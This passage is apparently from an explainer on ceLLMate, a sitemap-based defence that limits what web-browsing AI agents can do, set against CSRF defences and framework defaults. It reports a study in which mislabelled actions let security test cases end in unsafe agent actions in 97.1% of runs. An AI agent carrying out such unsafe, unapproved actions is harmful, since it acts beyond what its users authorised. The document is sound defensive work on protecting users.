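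CSRF defences require the least work from site developers when a framework or browser turns them on by default. Chrome did this with SameSite, but only a quarter of the frameworks in the 2021 study had defences on by default. Agent sitemaps would probably spread slowly if every site had to write its own.

A framework can add the same kind of token to every form without any information about what the form does, but a sitemap has to describe what each request does, such as deleting a project or adding a comment. Meng and colleagues suggest generating sitemaps from popular frameworks, which often already list addresses and the code that handles each one. This could produce a first draft, but someone would still have to identify the payee and amount in a bank's form and describe them in terms Alice could understand.

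Frameworks could automate more of the work for grants by requiring a grant whose hash covers every field in a form except those that change each time, such as the anti-CSRF token. The site's developer wouldn't have to decide which fields mattered, but would still need to describe the fields for the approval screen.

Incorrect descriptions of actions can remove the protection altogether. When Xu and colleagues labelled actions that change data as read-only, 97.1% of 9,584 security test cases ended in an unsafe action. Websites make a similar mistake when they let a GET request change something. Where a sitemap is incomplete, the agent has only the protection it would have had without ceLLMate.

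Meng and colleagues expect that developers will write sitemaps to protect their users. The researchers chose to work with ordinary web requests partly because they doubt that most websites will soon offer agents a separate interface through MCP. They note that TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, took about two decades to reach a majority of websites.
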